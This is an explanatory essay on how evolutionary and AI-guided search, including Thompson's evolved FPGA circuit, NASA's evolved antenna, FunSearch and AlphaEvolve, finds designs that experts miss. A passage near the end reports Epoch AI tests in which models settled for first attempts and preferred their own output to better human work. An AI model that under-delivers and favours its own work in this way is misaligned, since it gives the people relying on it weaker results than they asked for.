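The four players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 ideas tested, results improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. With so few players and no comparison group, this shows only that such teaching may be possible. The later puzzles could have been easier, or the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves.

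In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, so that Black would drive it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the black king's position. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen, worth nine points, for two pieces worth six in total, and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses.

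An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), suggests why people miss such plans. Players learn to control the centre, develop their pieces and bring the king to safety, and these rules affect which ideas they consider relevant. They also have limited time and energy, so they often simplify a good position or choose a move that is harder to get wrong. AlphaZero's training gave it no reason to win quickly or avoid complications. Schut and colleagues offer this as speculation, but it agrees with Zijlstra's reasons for avoiding the German opening.

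The grandmasters' old habits also persisted after the lessons. In the second round of puzzles, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments but then chose a different one.

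## Designs that no person has to understand

Engineers usually analyse a design before they build it, because building a bad circuit or telescope is expensive. This limits them to designs they know how to analyse. They seldom list this as a requirement, because nearly everything they draw already meets it. A program that only tests candidates and keeps the best ones doesn't need to analyse them, so it can produce designs that engineers don't know how to analyse.

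In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) describes how people keep a design analysable. They break the system into parts they can understand one at a time, restrict how the parts affect each other, and then treat each group of parts as a single unit in a larger design. If 100 parts can all affect one another, an engineer has 4,950 pairs to consider. Sorting the parts into ten modules of ten that interact only as wholes reduces this to 495, with 45 pairs inside each module and 45 pairs of modules.

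Known shapes and symmetry save engineers work in a similar way. Engineers already have formulas and decades of measurements for standard types of antenna, and if they make an antenna's four arms identical, they have to work out the design of only one arm.

These restrictions differ from the habits in the fixation experiments, where people could have found the better answer but didn't, because even an engineer without such habits would struggle to design a circuit whose parts interact freely. Thompson points out that designing one on paper would mean solving the equations for every piece of metal and silicon together, at every stage of the work.

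Lifting the restrictions can't make the best available design worse. If H is the set of designs that people can analyse and S is the set of everything that will run, H lies inside S, so

max score in S ≥ max score in H.

The formula doesn't reveal how big the difference is, or whether a search will ever find the better designs in a much larger space.

### A circuit without a clock

Thompson, then at the University of Sussex, used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that software can rewire. He used only a ten-by-ten corner of its cells. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell computed and how it connected to its neighbours, so there were 2^1800 possible circuits to search, or about 10^542.

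The circuit had to tell apart two tones, square waves of 1 and 10 kilohertz, by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the input lasts very roughly 100,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

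A computer tested each candidate on the chip itself. It loaded the candidate's 1,800 bits, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measured the average output voltage. The score was essentially the difference between the averages for the two tones. In earlier experiments, the score had depended only on whether the output was above or below a threshold, and the search failed. Thompson's explanation is that evolution needs an objective that rewards very small improvements.

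The evolutionary search kept 50 candidates and ran for 5,000 generations, which came to about 250,000 tests, a negligible fraction of the possible circuits. At five seconds per test, the search took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else. No circuit in the first generation could do any part of the task. By generation 220, the best one more or less copied its input to its output, and by about generation 4,100 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

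During Thompson's search, circuits produced voltages that he said "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". A logic gate is a small group of transistors that can take any voltage in a range. To reason in ones and zeros, digital designers follow rules that keep the transistors fully on or fully off. One such rule allows feedback loops to act only at set moments, usually the ticks of a clock. Thompson's search could break this rule, and the final circuit is full of unclocked loops.

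To find out which cells mattered, Thompson used a program that fixed cells at constant values and kept each change only if performance did not suffer. All but 32 cells could be fixed this way. Some of those 32 had no wired path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse, in one case severely. Thompson suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, both kinds of interaction that conventional design tries to rule out.

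He thought it reasonable to say that a human designer would have needed much more silicon, though he admitted that a genius might prove him wrong. He did not compare the circuit with a human design for the same hundred cells.

### What the circuit depended on

The circuit worked perfectly over the ten-degree range in which it had evolved, centred on about 31 °C. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening, the output became slightly unsteady.

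The circuit's performance also depended on where it was on the chip. Loaded into a different region of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its score. However, another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations the search recovered perfect performance. The best circuit also worked less well on another chip of the same type.

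A conventional digital circuit works on every chip of its type because its designers rely only on behaviour that the manufacturer guarantees. Thompson's evaluator tested circuits on one patch of silicon in one room, and their scores did not depend on whether they worked anywhere else. He proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. Circuits that relied on the peculiarities of one chip would then tend to score worse, although nobody could test every combination of conditions.

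Later attempts to explain the circuit only partly succeeded. Engineers could divide it into three sections by treating its gates as ordinary logic. They found that the circuit makes its decision within 200 nanoseconds of the end of each high pulse in the input, based on the pulse's length. But they detected no activity in the circuit during the pulse, so they could not tell how it measured the length. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. Their best guess was that a stray electrical charge slowly builds up or drains away. They could better explain the unconnected cells, which sit next to or on signal paths whose exact delays matter.

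A circuit with feedback loops can run normally for a long time and then abruptly change its behaviour, which five-second tests would not reveal. The partial analysis of this circuit showed that every high pulse resets it to the same stable state, so such a change is very unlikely. An engineer could therefore trust the circuit to keep working without knowing how it measured time.

Researchers still evolve circuits of this kind. *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024) describes a way to evolve them on a modern FPGA. Preparing a new configuration for such a chip normally takes hours or days, so a search through thousands of generations would take years. The paper's method rewrites the cells' logic directly, which shortens the search to hours or days. It tests candidates on the real chip for much the same reason Thompson did.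 A simulation would be slow and would probably miss details of the hardware.

### An antenna for three small satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission needed antennas for three satellites that were each about half a metre across. A contractor designed one antenna by conventional methods, while a group led from NASA's Ames Research Center evolved another. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) describes the first version of the evolved antenna.

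The antenna had to weigh under 165 grams and fit in a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide. It had to send and receive at two frequencies, with adequate strength in every compass direction at angles between 40 and 80 degrees from vertical. Each candidate was a short program in a drawing language, with commands to add a length of wire or to turn. The program drew one arm, and the software added three copies at right angles to complete the antenna.

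The evaluator was NEC4, a standard simulator of electromagnetic fields. The score combined the power reflected back from the antenna, the shortfall in signal strength, and the number of directions in which the signal was too weak. The software scored each design several times with small random errors in its angles and wire thickness, and counted only the worst result. This penalized designs that would work only if a technician bent every wire perfectly. Antennas evolved this way also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies.

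The initial design took about ten hours of computing, according to SpaceNews. The winner looked like a bent twig, and Lohn and colleagues called it an "unusual organic-looking structure" that expert designers would probably not produce. The program that drew it was also untidy, sometimes using up to a dozen turns to set the angle between wires when two are enough. A prototype met the mission's requirements when tested in a chamber that absorbs radio echoes.

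Then NASA moved the mission to a lower orbit, so the satellites also needed coverage overhead. The first search had been kept simple by considering only antennas with four identical arms, but none of these could meet the new requirement because they send no signal straight up. Linden, Hornby and colleagues changed the search to a single arm. They also banned branching wires, which had been hard to make precisely enough. Within a month they had a new antenna, and on 22 March 2006 it became the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

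On a model of the satellite, two of the contractor's antennas were 38% efficient, one contractor antenna paired with one evolved antenna was 80% efficient, and two evolved antennas were 93% efficient. The evolved design also needed no phasing circuit and took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the contractor's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the contractor, who had aimed for a stronger signal near the horizon, which the mission's managers wanted but did not require. The team's accounts also differ. *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (Lohn, Hornby and Linden, 2008) calls the performance of the first evolved antennas "comparable" to that of the contractor's, while *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011) reports that they outperformed the contractor's. At the least, a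 shape that no expert would have drawn worked as well as a conventional one and had fewer parts.

Even when nobody fully understands a design, a new search can sometimes replace the understanding an engineer would need to adapt it, as long as somebody can still run the evaluator and build the result. Here the engineers changed the objective and searched again, which took less than a month. Thompson adapted his circuit with an extra 100 generations of search. Searching again does not help with a fault in a satellite that is already in orbit. A technician can repair a modular device by working out which function has failed and replacing the part responsible, but in Thompson's circuit most functions do not belong to any one part.

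### Radio chips made of pixels

Designers of high-frequency radio chips usually start with a known layout and adjust its dimensions, as *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* explains. At these frequencies the shape of every metal strip affects the signal, so a new layout can require years of expertise. In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design* (2024), Karahan, Liu and colleagues at Princeton present a method that does not need a known layout. They report that it produces designs in minutes, and describe the designs it can reach as a "previously inaccessible design space".

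In a related paper, *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, Karahan, Shao and Sengupta divide a surface into small squares, which together can form almost any shape. If each square is either metal or empty, a 20 by 20 grid gives a search space of 2^400 layouts. This is about 10^120, which is also Shannon's estimate for the number of variations of a chess game.

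Evaluation is the slow step, because calculating the fields around a single layout takes a lot of computing. The Princeton researchers therefore train a neural network to predict the result of that calculation. The network estimates the scattering parameters, which describe how much of a signal entering at each terminal comes back and how much leaves at each of the others. A search can then use the network to test huge numbers of layouts. This adds a second layer of approximation, since the network may be wrong about layouts unlike those in its training data. Measurements on finished hardware are therefore much better evidence than the network's predictions.

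Several groups have now built such hardware. Much of the recent work concerns the Doherty amplifier, which saves power by using one amplifier at low output and adding a second when the signal is strong. Their outputs are joined by a network of metal strips called the combiner, which must add the two signals, keep them in step and present each amplifier with the right electrical load. A person would normally give these jobs to separate sections of the network, but a pixelated combiner does them all in one irregular patch of metal.

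One prototype of this kind delivered about 25 watts at frequencies from 1.9 to 2.5 gigahertz. It turned 51% to 63% of its supply power into radio signal at full output, and 48% to 54% at a quarter of full output. In *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier*, Zhou, Chang and Widén (2026) built two prototypes, using a neural network as the evaluator and an evolutionary search to choose the pixels.

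In these amplifiers, engineers have given up understanding only the combiner. They still decide what it must do at its terminals and can measure it there, but the search determines what happens between them. Thompson's circuit had no such boundary, because cells could affect others they weren't connected to. Well-defined terminals make a strange component much easier to test and to replace as a unit, even if nobody can repair it by adjusting one part.

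Other work gives the search control over more of the chip. *Inverse Design of Multilayered Pixelated mm-Wave Power Amplifiers* describes algorithms that lay out the whole core of an amplifier, including its transistors, in a few days with very little human help. The chips have been fabricated and tested. A team at Florida A&M University and Florida State University has designed a microwave power splitter without a fixed starting layout, according to FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design*.

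Some designers are also reintroducing human restrictions. *Generative Deep-Learning Design of Single- and Dual-Polarized Four-Port MIMO Antennas* (2026) requires the pixel layouts to be symmetrical so that the search can cover the space efficiently. If the four quarters of a 20-by-20 grid must match, only 100 squares can be set independently, and the number of layouts falls from 10^120 to about 10^30. Symmetry can evidently help a machine by shrinking the search, which has little to do with making the design easier to understand. But it may also exclude the best design, as it did for ST5 after the change of orbit.

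### Detectors for gravitational waves

Gravitational waves stretch and squeeze space by tiny amounts. The LIGO observatories detect them by splitting a laser beam, sending the halves down two four-kilometre arms, and comparing the light that returns. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) searched for better arrangements of the same kinds of components.

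One laser, two detectors and four mirrors or beam splitters can be arranged in 3,000 ways, and with ten such elements there are more than 100 million arrangements. Each arrangement also has continuous settings, such as how reflective a mirror is. To avoid going through the arrangements one by one, Krenn and colleagues defined a grid of cells with lasers feeding in from the edges. Each cell is a beam splitter (or a one-way optical device) surrounded by four mirrors. Making a mirror perfectly transparent amounts to removing it, so the same grid can produce different detector designs. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable settings, and a five-by-five grid has 463. One choice of values for these settings reproduces Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO design.

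Finesse, a simulator that physicists already use for such detectors, evaluated the designs. It calculated each design's sensitivity at 100 frequencies in the target range, because testing fewer often led to what Krenn and colleagues call "pathological solutions". Designs lost points if their mirrors or sensors had to withstand too much light, and the components had to stay within limits like Voyager's.

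The search program, Urania, ran 1,000 optimisations in parallel. Each took a design from a shared pool, where better designs were more likely to be chosen. It altered the design slightly at random to escape local optima, then improved its settings step by step. Another part of the program removed components that made no difference. Scores often stayed flat for long periods, then jumped when the search found a new strategy. The work used about 1.5 million processor-hours, or about 170 years on a single processor.

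The search produced 50 designs that beat Voyager, the best human design, in simulation. To make the comparison stricter, Krenn and colleagues first optimised more than 50 of Voyager's own settings for each target, so any remaining advantage had to come from a new arrangement.

| Target | Frequencies (Hz) | Largest gain in sensitivity over Voyager | Largest gain over optimised Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
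| Many kinds of source | 20–5,000 | 6.8 times | 4.2 times |
| Mergers of very early black holes | 10–30 | 9.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 5.0 times | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron star mergers | 800–3,000 | 9.0 times | 5.3 times |

Much of the apparent gain for early black holes seems to come from tuning that people could have applied to the existing design, while the new arrangement matters more for supernovae.

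These are the largest gains at any frequency in the range. The average gain is lower, at a factor of 1.6 for supernovae and 4.1 for neutron stars. The neutron star gain could still multiply the number of observable events by nearly 70, because a detector that senses events 4.1 times as far away covers 4.1³, or about 69, times as much space. The comparisons include quantum noise and laser noise, while Krenn and colleagues analysed heat-related noise separately. All the results are simulated, so they are weaker evidence than the tests of the antenna and the amplifiers.

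Krenn and colleagues then studied how several of the best designs worked and found the same unusual layout in most of them. In LIGO, a beam splitter divides one laser beam between the arms. In the new layout, each arm has its own laser, and the light from the two arms meets at a beam splitter in the corner of an L. If the lasers are exactly out of step, their light has opposite signs at the beam splitter's two outputs, but the signal from a gravitational wave has the same sign at both. A mirror across one output can therefore make the laser light cancel at the other while the signals add up.

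This layout responds to gravitational waves just as LIGO's does, so it does not explain the whole improvement. But it allows weaker lasers. One design uses two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager uses one 152-watt laser. The beam splitter also recycles both the laser power and the signal, which LIGO does with two separate mirrors. Two of the other designs keep both outputs open and use the leftover laser light to amplify the signal and reduce quantum noise.

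This is the most successful of the explanations, because physicists can now use the idea in detectors they design themselves. It probably succeeded because Urania worked with simulated mirrors and lasers whose behaviour physicists already understood, and had removed the useless ones. Thompson's circuit, by contrast, used properties of silicon that nobody had put into a model. Dharna and colleagues argue that unexpected machine designs advance science when researchers add rigorous checks and their own judgement. Detectors need those checks and that judgement more than antennas do, since nobody can build 50 detectors to see which works. Krenn and colleagues have published all 50 designs so that other physicists can look for further principles in them.

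## The machine's own habits, and search guided by language models

Scherer argued that human preconceptions do not limit AI systems, so these systems can reach solutions people miss. AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without human games, is good evidence for this. But a program without human preconceptions can still have other preconceptions, and a theorem from 1997 shows that any search needs some to work well.

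### The no-free-lunch theorem

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved that all search methods perform equally well on average across all possible objectives, so a method that beats random guessing on some objectives must do worse than random guessing on others.

A small example shows why. Suppose three designs, A, B and C, differ only in length, with B between the other two. Each design either works or fails, so there are eight possible objectives. Two programs try to find as many working designs as possible, but can test only two designs each. Both start with A. The sensible program tests B next if A works, because B is similar to A, and tests C if A fails. The perverse program does the reverse.

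| Designs that work | Sensible program finds | Perverse program finds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 2 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 2 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

The totals are equal because, across all eight cases, A's result gives no information about B or C. When A works, B and C each work half the time.

The sensible program does better only if similar designs tend to perform similarly. Across the six of the eight cases where performance changes at most once from A to C, the sensible program finds seven working designs and the perverse one finds five. Across the other two, where B performs differently from both its neighbours, the sensible program finds one and the perverse program finds three.

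The general result is

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where the sums run over every possible objective f. Here a₁ and a₂ are any two search methods, m is the number of different candidates tested, and d is the list of scores they produced. One consequence is that a program that always climbs towards higher scores does no better, on average, than one that always heads for lower scores, even when the aim is a high score. The theorem ignores computing time and applies only to methods that learn about the objective by testing candidates.

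However, real problems are not a random sample of all possible objectives. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) points out that many possible objectives are unnatural and would never arise in real problems. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint show that when every objective in a set is equally likely, search methods tie if and only if reshuffling any objective's scores among the candidates always produces another objective in the set. The six orderly cases above fail this test because they include the case where only A works but not the one where only B works. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the kinds of problem people face in practice are unlikely to pass it.

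Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that nobody should assume that all objectives are equally likely. But he argues that somebody has to know what structure real problems have, not just that they have some, and choose a method that matches it. Decades of research on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, have presumably produced methods that suit the routes researchers care about.

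The theorem therefore rules out one reading of Scherer's claim, that a machine can succeed just by having no preconceptions. Good search is still possible, but the machine needs assumptions that fit the problem, whether or not people share them.

### Where the assumptions enter

Some assumptions enter through the representation, the form in which a program stores a candidate. Coley, Eyke and Jensen (2020), in *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part II*, describe a search for drugs that block a blood-clotting enzyme. The program could choose only among 160,000 products of a single type of four-ingredient reaction, so that chemists could make whatever it picked. In all the studies they discuss, people had assumed, openly or not, that the restricted space contained a good solution. Coley and colleagues suggest that a wider space may raise the odds of an unexpected or better result.

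The allowed changes matter too, because they determine which candidates are neighbours. Suppose a program stores a whole number in binary and changes one digit at a time. Seven is 0111 and eight is 1000, so the program needs four changes to get from one to the other. It may never get there if the numbers in between score badly. In Gray code, another notation, seven is 0100 and eight is 1100, so one change is enough. Even with the same objective, a local optimum in one notation may not be one in the other.

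A learning method also has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some solutions over others that score equally well on its data. C-Path's formula, for instance, penalised the weight on each feature, which favoured explanations that used only a few features. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that neural networks do well on real problems because they are biased towards simple patterns, which real problems tend to have. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Data with a simple pattern are very rare among all possible data, because fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a description more than ten bits shorter than themselves.

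Machine search picks up human preconceptions most directly from training data. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol was first trained on human games. Language models learn from far more human work, because they are trained to predict enormous amounts of text and code. A search that uses a language model to propose candidates therefore inherits many of the rules of thumb that people have written down.

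### FunSearch and the cap set problem

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, is a well-documented search of this kind. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied it to the cap set problem, which resembles the card game SET. Each of the game's 81 cards has four features, each with three possible values. Three cards form a set if, for every feature, their values are all the same or all different. The largest collection that contains no set has 20 cards.

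Mathematicians ask the same question for cards with n features and call a collection without a set a cap set. They know the exact answer only up to six features. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch contained 496 of them.

FunSearch looks for a short program that generates the collection, rather than for the collection itself. The researchers wrote most of this program, which they called the skeleton, by hand. It goes through the cards in order of priority and adds each one unless doing so would complete a set. The language model writes only the function that gives each card its priority. A poor function therefore leads to a small cap set, but never to an invalid one.

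The search starts with a function that gives every card the same priority, and then repeats this loop:

1. FunSearch picks two earlier functions from one of several separate populations, called islands. It favours functions that score well and are short.
2. It places them in a prompt, with the lower-scoring one first, and labels them as versions 0 and 1. Below them it adds the empty heading of version 2.
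3. The language model writes version 2.
4. The evaluator runs the program with the new function and measures the cap set. It discards functions that crash, run for too long or give invalid output.
5. FunSearch adds the new function to the island that its parents came from. Every four hours, it clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each of them with the best function from a surviving island.

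The islands keep the search from settling too early on variations of one idea. Romera-Paredes and colleagues typically used 15 copies of the language model and 150 evaluators at once, and generated around a million functions. With eight features, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 cards, though only four of 140 runs reached that size.

### The symmetry in the code

FunSearch's other result concerns how fast cap sets grow. The size of the largest one grows roughly as Cⁿ, but nobody knows the exact value of C. Before FunSearch, mathematicians had proved that it lies between 2.2180 and 2.756. They raise the lower bound by using admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones.

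FunSearch found an admissible set with twelve coordinates that raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. When Romera-Paredes and colleagues read the code, they noticed that it treated the coordinates as four groups of three. They confirmed that rotating the coordinates within any group left the set unchanged, then restricted the search to sets with this symmetry. The smaller search space let FunSearch handle more coordinates and raise the bound to 2.2202, the largest improvement in 20 years. In 1,000 dimensions, the increase from 2.2180 to 2.2202 would make the cap set about 2.7 times as large.

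The symmetry came from a bias in the search. The supplement to the FunSearch paper reports that three of five runs found a complete admissible set with twelve coordinates, and that all three sets were symmetric, although fewer than 1% of such sets are. Without a bias towards symmetry, the chance of all three being symmetric would be less than one in a million. Romera-Paredes and colleagues offer two explanations. A symmetric set needs a shorter program, and FunSearch is biased towards short programs. The language model was also trained on code written by people, so it tends to write code with similar traits.

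Here the habit helped because the problem has good symmetric solutions. The researchers also replaced the language model with random changes to the code. Even after more than 50 million programs, these runs never came within 240 vectors of a target set of 3,003. With the language model, two of five runs reached the target, in about two million programs. If anything, the comparison favored the random changes, because the researchers had tuned them so that they could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs. Part of the language model's advantage is that it writes code that runs. Still, this is good evidence that habits learned from people can make a search much more effective.

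FunSearch also improved on best fit, a common human rule of thumb for bin packing, where items of different sizes must be packed into as few bins as possible as they arrive. Best fit puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. FunSearch started from this rule and changed it to use the fullest bin only when the item fits very tightly. Otherwise, the new rule usually picks a bin with more space, because a small gap is unlikely to be filled later. In simulations with 100,000 items, best fit exceeded the theoretical minimum number of bins by 3.79%, and the new rule exceeded it by 0.03%.

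This rule is a small change to a method people already used, and it makes sense once someone explains it.

The limits of FunSearch's cap set work came mainly from its human framework. *X-evolve* (2025) describes a later search guided by a language model that used a larger admissible set and raised the bound only to 2.2203. In September 2026, the mathematician Eric Naslund announced a bound of 2.22175. *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026) then proved that C is above 2.2292, a gain more than three times as large as FunSearch's. Earlier methods, including admissible sets, required the small building blocks to be cap sets. Lu's construction lets the blocks contain forbidden triples and uses other rules to keep those triples out of the final set. FunSearch could not have reached this construction by testing more functions, because its skeleton produced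 only admissible sets.

### AlphaEvolve and its successors

In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, which can change much larger parts of a program than FunSearch and has found faster ways to multiply matrices. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the same basic division of work between a language model and an evaluator. Fawzi (2026) says in the talk *FunSearch* that AlphaEvolve has helped make progress on hundreds of mathematical problems.

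People still have to set up the search. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the programmer provides expert instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that subject experts spent many months working out the hidden constraints that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. Fawzi, who helped to create FunSearch, says choosing a good skeleton is crucial.

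A stronger language model may matter less than this preparation, at least for some problems. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026) describes mathematicians using an open-source version of FunSearch at a total cost of about $10. They occasionally tried larger models and noticed no improvement, but they did not test this systematically.

Other groups have built open-source systems similar to AlphaEvolve, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

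Final scores don't show whether such systems find new ideas or refine old ones. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) therefore examined every change in 121 runs across four systems, five language models and 16 tasks. The most common change was adjusting a number in the program. Changes to the program's overall structure were rarer, but their odds of improving the score were about one and a half times as high.

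Much of the apparent progress came from adjusting numbers. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned their constants with a standard optimiser, using only 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program did at least as well as the best program from the whole run. One run reached a score of 0.521 after 100 steps, but tuning a program from the middle of that run gave 0.886.

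The systems also added back code they had deleted. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code that the language model added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five steps before. Some of these may be ordinary lines that many programs need. But the share of repeated lines grew during 118 of the 121 runs, so the searches increasingly returned to code they had dropped. The chess experts who kept looking back at the squares of their first idea had a similar problem, though probably for different reasons.

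### New ideas and first attempts

These results raise the old question of whether language models can produce new knowledge or only recombine what they have read. Dharna and colleagues argue that programs that learn from rewards can invent new knowledge, because a strategy can earn a high reward even if no person has used it. FunSearch's evaluator can likewise give a high score to a solution that no person has thought of. The cap set of 512 cards can't have been in the training data, because nobody had found one before.

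A more recent case suggests that a language model can supply the main idea itself. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees, the problem of finding the cheapest way to connect all the points in a network, given the cost of each possible link. The algorithm makes no random choices and runs in linear time, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of links. Computer scientists had looked for such an algorithm for decades. Scott Aaronson, in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), quotes the three researchers as writing that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

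This is strong evidence that training on human work doesn't confine a model to what experts have already thought of. But it is little help in estimating how often models produce new ideas, because researchers are much more likely to publish successful attempts than failed ones.

The research group Epoch AI ran tests that included the failures. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of invention.

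The following month, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is satisficing in Simon's sense, but the models were poor at judging what was good enough.

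GPT-6.2 Astra was among the models in the November tests, so the same model can produce a major new idea in one setting and settle for a first attempt in another. One likely reason is that a proof has to be correct at every step and specialists can check it, while a research report has no such test. The model writing a report has to judge for itself whether to continue. FunSearch avoids this problem because its loop repeatedly prompts the model for another version, however good the last one was.

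### How alike the ideas are

Asking a language model for more ideas helps only if the ideas differ. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had a model generate 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics. After they removed near-duplicates, only about 200 per topic remained. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 200 is about 2.7 standard deviations above average, while the best of 4,000 different ideas would be about 3.6 above. The model was from 2024, so the numbers may differ for current ones.

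In the same study, specialists who didn't know which ideas came from the model rated its ideas as more novel than those of human experts, though slightly less feasible. An idea can therefore seem original to a person even if the model produces it again and again. This makes surprise less reliable as evidence of a wide search. A model that examines only a few kinds of idea may still surprise people because its habits differ from theirs.

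The sameness can spread to people who use the models. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) let some writers use story ideas from a language model. Readers rated these stories as more creative than those written without such ideas, but the stories also resembled one another more. Human experts become alike through years of shared training, and a popular model might have a similar effect much faster.

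A test in chip design gave a more mixed result. Sankaralingam (2026), in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, gave language models design problems from published papers with the solutions removed. In 165 runs, 32% of the answers matched the published solution exactly, and 64% were valid alternatives. Some of the exact matches may be recalled, because the papers could have been in the models' training data. The alternatives show that the models could produce other solutions, but those solutions were not necessarily better. Sankaralingam is also arguing a case, and predicts that purely human research on chip architecture will be obsolete within two years.

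### Joining distant fields

Language models have one clear advantage over human specialists: they have read about nearly everything. If there are 1,000 specialised fields, they form 499,500 pairs, and most pairs have probably never had an expert in both. So a routine method in one field might solve a problem in another, and nobody has noticed.

This has happened without AI. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers linked fish oil to thinner blood, while others linked thick blood to Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers lose circulation in the cold. The two groups of papers hardly ever cited each other. Specialists already knew both facts, and Swanson's only new step was to combine them and suggest fish oil as a treatment. A later clinical trial gave the idea some support.

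A model trained on both groups of papers could in principle make thousands of such connections. Its training data would then be a source of unexpected solutions, even though all of it came from people. But the model may not connect the two fields. If it favours the most common continuation of a text, it will tend to stay within the field the question came from.

People can design a search to counter this tendency. Sankaralingam's system includes a step that searches for other fields with a problem of the same structure. Yang, Kittur and colleagues (2026) note in *Scanvas* that most brainstorming tools that use language models blend features or produce variations of an idea. Their system first lists what each part of a design does, what else it could do and what problems it causes. It then looks for parts that could serve a second purpose, much as an electric car's motor can also work as a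 generator to recover energy during braking. In a study with 12 professional designers, the system led to better combinations of ideas than an ordinary brainstorming tool that also used a language model.

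## When the machine's choice is provably the best

The evolved antenna, the gravitational-wave detectors and the cap set of 512 cards all beat what people had before, but better solutions may exist. For some other problems, a computer or a mathematical proof has shown that the machine's solution is the best possible. An expert who finds such a solution odd can still ask whether it solves the right problem.

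### What the proof has to contain

A proof of optimality requires a solution with a known score and an argument that no other candidate scores better. In the card game SET, it is easy to check that a given collection of 20 cards contains no set, but much harder to show that every collection of 21 cards contains one. Mathematicians have done both, so 20 is a proven optimum. For a version of the game with eight features per card, they have found a collection of 512 cards with no set but have not proved that a larger one is impossible, so 512 is only the best known solution. A collection is a local optimum if adding any other card would create a set, but a very different collection may be larger.

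One way to prove that no candidate is better is to check them all, individually or in groups that can be ruled out together. The other is to prove a limit that applies to every candidate, including those nobody has thought of. Suppose a program has to sort three numbers by comparing two at a time. The numbers can be in six different orders. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so two comparisons can distinguish at most four orders, and no method can always sort three numbers with only two comparisons. A known method does it with three, so three is the optimum.

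The limit in this example is called a lower bound on the resources needed. Any working method gives an upper bound, because the best method can't need more than that one. When a method's upper bound equals the lower bound, no other method can use fewer resources.

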